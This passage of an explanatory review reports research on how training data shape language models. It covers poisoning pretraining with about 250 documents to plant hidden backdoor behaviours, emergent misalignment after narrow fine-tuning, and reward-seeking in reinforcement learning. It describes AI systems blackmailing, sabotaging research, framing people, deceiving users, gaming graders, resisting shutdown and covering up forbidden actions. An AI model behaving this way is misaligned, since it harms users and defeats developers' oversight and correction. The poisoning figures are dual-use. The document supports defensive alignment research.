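Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the opposite case by adding malicious documents to pretraining data to give models a behaviour that stays hidden in ordinary use. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the corpus, such as 0.1%. For a corpus of 260 billion tokens, 0.1% would be about 155,000 documents of the average length in this study.

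In fact, 250 documents were enough for every model from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, while 100 were never enough. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens in total, so their share fell as the corpus grew:

| Model parameters | Training tokens | Malicious share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 6 billion | 0.0070% |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
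| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The share fell 43-fold from the first row to the last. If the largest model had required the share in the second row, it would have needed about 5,400 documents.

Larger models learn from fewer examples, which might have offset the dilution. But the number of malicious examples also mattered more than their share of the data when model size stayed the same. The two smaller models gave similar results when trained on half and on double the usual amount of data. When the researchers fine-tuned an existing 8-billion-parameter model, raising the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the number of malicious ones needed.

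These were simple behaviours, and more complex ones may need more documents. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a hidden behaviour. Souly and colleagues did not test whether behaviours learned in pretraining would survive realistic post-training.

### Why some things need a minimum share

The invented biographies seem to contradict this result. A small model saw each biography about 3,000 times in 512 billion tokens and learned almost none of them. Each biography appeared about six times as often per billion tokens as the malicious documents did in the largest model's data.

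Gu and colleagues found that either measure can matter, depending on the mixture. When biographies made up more than 40% of the tokens, halving their share doubled the training needed to reach a given accuracy, so the model needed to see the biographies about the same number of times whatever their share. Below 40%, the required training grew much faster, and the number of times the model saw the biographies no longer predicted accuracy well.

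The threshold formula could also make the required number of occurrences of a fact nearly constant as models grow. With the measured exponent of 1.15, the minimum frequency for learning a fact falls 34-fold between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The training data grew 22-fold over the same range, so the required number of occurrences would fall by only about a third.

But this cannot be the whole explanation. For a model of fixed size, the formula gives a fixed threshold share, so the required number of documents should grow in proportion to the data. If 250 documents are enough with double the usual data, about 63 should be enough with half, but 100 were too few.

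A possible explanation is that some rare patterns face less competition than others, in two ways. The first is competition from contrary evidence. Suppose 250 documents state that a "plimb" is a boat hook, and no others mention the word. All the evidence about plimbs agrees, however large the corpus is. If 250 documents state that Paris is the capital of Italy, millions of others contradict them, and adding more ordinary text makes the false statement even less probable. The documents' share of the evidence in similar contexts is what matters here, and their share of the whole corpus can be a poor guide to it.

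The second is competition for capacity. Each invented biography was also free of contradiction, but the model had to store five separate details for each of 320,000 people. The malicious documents all taught the same behaviour, which may take up very little capacity. This interpretation fits the results, but Souly and colleagues established only how many documents were needed, not why. An experiment could test it by varying how many different behaviours the documents teach and how much ordinary text contradicts them.

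The share clearly does matter for overall quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a fraction ε of the pretraining tokens at random and measured how much worse the models predicted clean text. The relative increase in *perplexity*, a measure of prediction error, was about

C × ε^a,

where C and a depend on the model and how long it has trained. If a were 0.5, for example, cutting the corrupted share to a hundredth would cut the damage to a tenth. Random corruption probably affects ordinary contexts, where clean text provides competing evidence, so it makes sense that its share matters.

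### Consequences for choosing data

A group of documents can have an effect out of proportion to its share of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, removing over 8% of the documents barely changed general test scores. In another study, adding documents that made up 0.00016% of the training tokens gave a 13-billion-parameter model a new behaviour. Developers therefore need to know how many documents are in the group and whether they all teach the same thing, as well as their share of the data.

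In *Deep Ignorance*, 0.94% of about 410 million pretraining documents, or 3.9 million, met the strictest standard for hazardous content. If the keyword filter missed 2% of these, as it did in testing, about 80,000 remained. That is over 300 times as many as Souly and colleagues needed, yet the filtered models still lost much of their hazardous knowledge. The remaining documents were probably spread over so many facts that most facts appeared too rarely to learn, though the models might well have learned a single fact from the same number of documents about it.

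A filter that consistently misses 2% of hazardous documents also lets through twenty times as many when the corpus has twenty times as much data of the same kind. Rathi and Radford found that even small increases in labelling errors made filtering much less effective. Deleting more doubtful text made up for a poor classifier, but reduced the models' general performance somewhat.

Small trial runs can miss the effect of rare documents. Suppose a developer tests a 260-billion-token corpus by training a small model on a random sample of 12 billion tokens. If the corpus contains 250 malicious documents, the sample will contain about 12. Their share is unchanged, but there are too few to have an effect, so the developer won't see in the trial what will happen in the full run. To test for such effects, the developer would have to keep all the suspect documents in the sample. For trials of repeated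 data, by contrast, the remedy was to shrink the scarce source along with the run.

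## How do training examples shape conduct in new situations?

Most of the experiments so far test what a model can do. Training data also influence what a model does when it could act in several ways, such as whether an AI agent reports or hides its mistakes. Researchers call conduct *misaligned* when it goes against what developers and users intend, for example when a model deceives people or resists shutdown. Developers cannot write an example for every situation, so they depend on good conduct carrying over from the training examples to new situations.

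### Stories and articles about AI

Pretraining data include novels about murderous computers, news about chatbots and technical papers on how AI might deceive its makers. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text affects how a model behaves. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of mid-training data. The first was trained on ordinary data. For the second, the researchers filtered out most discussion of AI, about 9% of the pretraining data, and repeated some of the remaining text to replace it. The other two were trained on ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

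The test consisted of 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The misaligned action always brings some advantage, such as more resources or avoiding shutdown. Of the scenarios, 2,671 came from articles and similar sources, and the synthetic documents covered situations like these. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents.

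| Training data | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The textbook results show that the last model had learned more than the answers to particular scenarios. But Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions in the same format, so the textbook questions were new more in subject than in style.

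The ordinary model's 45% is hard to interpret because choosing at random would give 50%. That model may have had no consistent preference, whereas the one with 9% clearly had one. The models also had no post-training, so when the prompt told them that they were AI assistants, their choices reflected what they predicted an AI assistant would do. Picking the better of two written options is also much easier than behaving well throughout a long task with real tools.

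The synthetic documents are a poor substitute for natural ones. Other language models wrote about 2,800 documents of each kind per article question, in forms ranging from research papers to film plots. Each document described an AI making the relevant choice and explained why it had avoided the alternative. Ordinary writing about AI seldom concentrates on one decision or gives reasons so consistently. The experiment's roughly 7.5 million purpose-written documents may therefore have had more effect than the same amount of fiction and news would. The filtered model, which scored 14 and 18 points lower than the ordinary model, is better evidence about natural text. However, the filter removed neutral and favourable discussion of AI as well as hostile portrayals, so the result does not show that the hostile portrayals caused the ordinary model's higher scores. Adding documents about bad behaviour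 had little effect, possibly because the web already contains many examples.

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, using about 2 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. With a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, while the model with good examples did so 9% of the time. The gap between them narrowed from 36 percentage points to 25. The model with bad examples now did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that exposure to more misconduct early in training may make misconduct easier to target in post-training.

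Developers may not need to repeat pretraining, since adding the good examples only during mid-training, the last tenth of training before post-training, gave most of this benefit. General ability fell by at most 4 percentage points, averaged over seven benchmarks.

### How narrow training can change conduct broadly

Fine-tuning a model on one subject can also change its conduct on unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for eradicating humanity. This is *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave much more widely. Researchers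 have since produced it by training models on wrong advice in many fields and by rewarding cheating in reinforcement learning.

The effect depends on how much the model learns from the bad examples. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models and a few versions of the open model Phi-4 on data such as risky financial advice. In most cases, misalignment on other subjects rose as the loss on the training examples fell. They also varied how the learning rate rose and fell during training, hoping to find a model that had learned the financial advice equally well but behaved better elsewhere. None of the schedules made a meaningful difference.

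What a model learned before fine-tuning also matters. Zhang and colleagues asked pretrained and fine-tuned models the same 1,414 everyday questions and 320 questions about harmful subjects, and scored how harmless the answers were. The average correlation between scores before and after fine-tuning was about 0.30, so the earlier scores could account for only about 9% of the variation in the later ones. The pretrained models' internal activity while reading a question predicted more, between 20% and 50% of the variation in how harmless the answers were after fine-tuning.

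The content of the examples also matters. Zhang and colleagues took chemistry questions from a public question-and-answer site and fine-tuned models on either the most popular answers or the most heavily down-voted ones. The down-voted answers caused more misalignment, but the popular ones also caused some, so part of the effect may come from fine-tuning itself, which can weaken a model's earlier safety training.

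### Is the effect as broad as it looks?

Most studies of emergent misalignment use from a handful to about fifty questions and have another language model score the answers. Domingues and colleagues argue that the measured rates of misalignment depend on the questions, the judge and the cutoff score for counting an answer as misaligned. A model that has merely become less capable may also look misaligned.

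EMERGE, a benchmark of 3,202 questions, measures eight kinds of misconduct separately, including deception, flattery and dangerous advice. For each fine-tuned model, it leaves out questions on the subject of the fine-tuning. If a model was trained on insecure code, for example, writing malware would not be evidence of broad misalignment.

Domingues and colleagues tested eight open models on thirteen fine-tuning datasets. Models that gave misaligned answers equally often on the original questions could misbehave in quite different ways. One might be more deceptive while another gives more dangerous advice, so the two would probably need different remedies. The researchers fine-tuned each model only once per dataset, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

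They also made control versions of twelve datasets, with the same prompts but good answers. Training on these produced almost no misalignment, which seems to conflict with the chemistry result. One possible explanation is that popular answers from a website differ more from a model's usual answers than the control answers did. Another is that the two studies measured misalignment differently. Using the chemistry data with EMERGE could show which difference matters.

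### Four explanations and what they imply about variety

Researchers disagree about why narrow training has such broad effects. The explanations lead to different expectations about varied data:

| Explanation | What happens in fine-tuning | What it implies about variety |
|---|---|---|
| Stored character | The model already represents a harmful character, and the bad examples strengthen it | Bad examples from many fields should do more harm, because the character is what they have in common |
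| Implied intent | The model learns from the intention that the examples suggest | Variety in the reasons for an answer should matter more than variety in its subject |
| Easier solution | "Behave badly" is easier to learn than "behave badly only about finance" | Good examples from other fields should help the model learn the narrower rule |
| Forgetting | New training overwrites earlier safety training | Mixing in varied safety examples should help, even if the bad examples stay the same |

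Each explanation has some support. Betley and colleagues found that insecure code did not cause broad misalignment when the user had asked for it for a computer security class, which fits the implied intent explanation. The failure to find a better learning schedule fits the easier solution explanation, and the popular chemistry answers fit the forgetting explanation. More than one explanation could be right. For instance, a model that forgets its safety training might fall back on a character it learned in pretraining. As Domingues and colleagues point out, the evidence for each explanation comes from different models, data and training methods, so researchers cannot yet compare them fairly.

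These explanations affect the choice of remedy. If a developer mixes in good examples that all look alike, the model may learn to behave well only in settings that resemble those examples. Domingues and colleagues cite work in which attempted remedies produced models that passed the standard tests but still misbehaved when a prompt contained certain cues. The good examples probably need to be varied enough that a model cannot easily distinguish which situations call for good behaviour.

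### Teaching reasons as well as actions

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tried to make good conduct carry over to new situations. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Their main tests put a model in a fictional dilemma where it could achieve its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, almost all of its safety examples were conversations in which the model had no tools. The researchers think that when the models acted as agents, they fell back on what they had learned about AI in pretraining, including from science fiction. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in the research sabotage test when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which supports this explanation.

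As a remedy, the researchers trained the model on similar dilemmas, using only transcripts in which it behaved well. This worked poorly at first, but much better when they generated the transcripts with an added instruction, such as to be honest and to think carefully about the role of AI, and removed the instruction before training. The resulting answers discussed the ethics of the situation more often. Training was just as effective with examples in which the user, rather than Claude, faces the dilemma and Claude gives advice.

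| Training data added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Misaligned conduct, average of three tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning (about 30 million tokens) | 3% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning (about 85 million tokens) | 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas (3 million tokens) | About 1% |
| The same advice without a final revision | 19% |

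The advice data also generalised better. In a separate automated assessment of a broader range of behaviour, the model trained on advice had the best overall score, while training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misconduct. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, had the same problem. Anthropic trained it on dilemmas like those in the tests, and its blackmail rate was near zero. But in situations very different from those in its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such dilemmas.

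The table does not prove that advice is a better kind of example, because the advice answers were also edited more carefully. In the final revision, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the advice data were less effective than the dilemmas with ethical reasoning. The quality of the answers therefore mattered a great deal and may also explain some of the improvement in the broader assessment.

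Training on documents also worked, even though the documents did not resemble the tests. Kutasov and colleagues generated texts that discussed the constitution, along with stories about AI characters who acted in line with it. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. Training on both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment with a smaller Claude model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning. The researchers emphasised characters who handled criticism and conflict calmly, but they do not know which features of the stories mattered. Stories about any AI that was kind and ethical might have worked.

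Even superficial variety helped somewhat. The researchers made the system prompts more varied and added descriptions of tools, which were useless for the request, to conversations used in reinforcement learning. The model's behaviour in the dilemmas then improved faster. Perhaps tools were no longer a sign that a situation differed from those in its safety training.

Documents about principles can also change what a model learns from later examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on texts about a specification of desired behaviour before fine-tuning them. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on the specification in the earlier texts. This makes sense because a few good actions are usually compatible with many principles. If a training example shows an assistant declining to share a customer's address, the reason could be privacy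 or company policy, and the earlier texts may determine which principle the model learns.

OpenAI has also found evidence that good conduct learned through reinforcement learning can carry over to new situations. The training used realistic conversations about subjects such as health, law and education, which tested traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare under pressure or competing incentives.

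These successes do not mean that developers have solved the problem. Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey was writing seven months after *Teaching Claude Why* and referred to real misconduct by Claude and other AI systems, including attacks on computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Kutasov and colleagues tested many datasets on a few fictional scenarios and reported which ones worked best. Training on a few carefully written datasets may well carry over to new situations even though most alignment training does not.

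### Why reinforcement learning may spread reward-seeking

Reinforcement learning strengthens everything that contributed to a successful attempt, including habits that nobody intended to teach. One such habit is *reward-seeking*, which means working out what the grader will score highly and doing that, even when users or developers want something else.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring what makes some traits more common during training. The paper predicts that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments (sets of tasks with their own graders), such as reward-seeking.

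A simplified example shows why. Suppose a training run has 200 updates, and each update in which a strategy succeeds multiplies its weight by 1.05. Every environment has its own trick, which starts with 1,000 times the weight of general reward-seeking. Both strategies always succeed, but a trick gains weight only when its own environment comes up, while reward-seeking gains weight on every update.

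| Number of environments | Updates in each | Weight of a trick compared with reward-seeking at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 1,000 times as large |
| 2 | 100 | 7.6 times as large |
| 4 | 50 | 0.66 times as large |
| 10 | 20 | 0.15 times as large |

The trick stays ahead of reward-seeking with one environment, but reward-seeking overtakes it when the same amount of training is spread across ten. The example assumes that reward-seeking learned in one environment carries over fully to the others, which may not be true of a real model.

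Other researchers had already made similar arguments. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that training may favour widely applicable ways of thinking because it reinforces them in more circumstances. The blog post *Physics of RL* gives a simple mathematical model in which reward-seeking can become dominant even if it is very rare at first, provided the training is diverse enough. In that model, the diversity needed follows roughly a power law in the initial probability of reward-seeking.

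Apollo Research checked the framework against several reinforcement-learning set-ups. These checks support using the framework to measure what happened in a training run, but they do not establish whether varied training makes large models seek reward.

Direct evidence of reward-seeking is mixed. In July 2026, researchers from Apollo and OpenAI reported on versions of OpenAI's o3 model taken from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They used synthetic documents to teach each version that its grader would reward one behaviour while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more likely to do what the grader would reward. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect. The two models were trained differently, so both results could be right. Neither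 experiment tests the prediction about variety, because both compared stages of training and did not vary the number of environments.

### Why variety spreads both good and bad traits

Varied training makes it harder for a model to rely on features of one kind of example, so the model is more likely to learn what the examples have in common. In the regression experiments, the transformer learned the tasks' shared method of solution once it had trained on enough of them. Anthropic's advice conversations, documents and stories had little in common except the principles behind them, which may be why their effects carried over to blackmail scenarios. Reinforcement learning environments may all reward competent, honest work, but they also all have graders, so a model trained on them may learn to satisfy the grader instead.

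Suppose a developer trains a model in 100 environments, and honest work earns the reward 60% of the time in each. In 20 of them, the grader also accepts a shortcut that succeeds 90% of the time. A model that always works honestly earns the reward 60% of the time, while one that takes a shortcut wherever the grader accepts one, and works honestly elsewhere, earns it 66% of the time (0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 90%). If the developer adds more environments with the same share of faulty graders, reward-seeking keeps its advantage, but the model practises each particular shortcut less. Adding variety can therefore make the problem worse unless the developer also fixes the graders.

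If all the graders were perfect, honest work and reward-seeking would earn the same reward. The outcome would then depend partly on which was more likely, or easier to learn, when reinforcement learning began. Documents about principles and well-behaved AI could help by making honest work more likely from the start, but they may not be enough when the graders are faulty. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would make a model less likely to learn to cheat in environments that encourage cheating.
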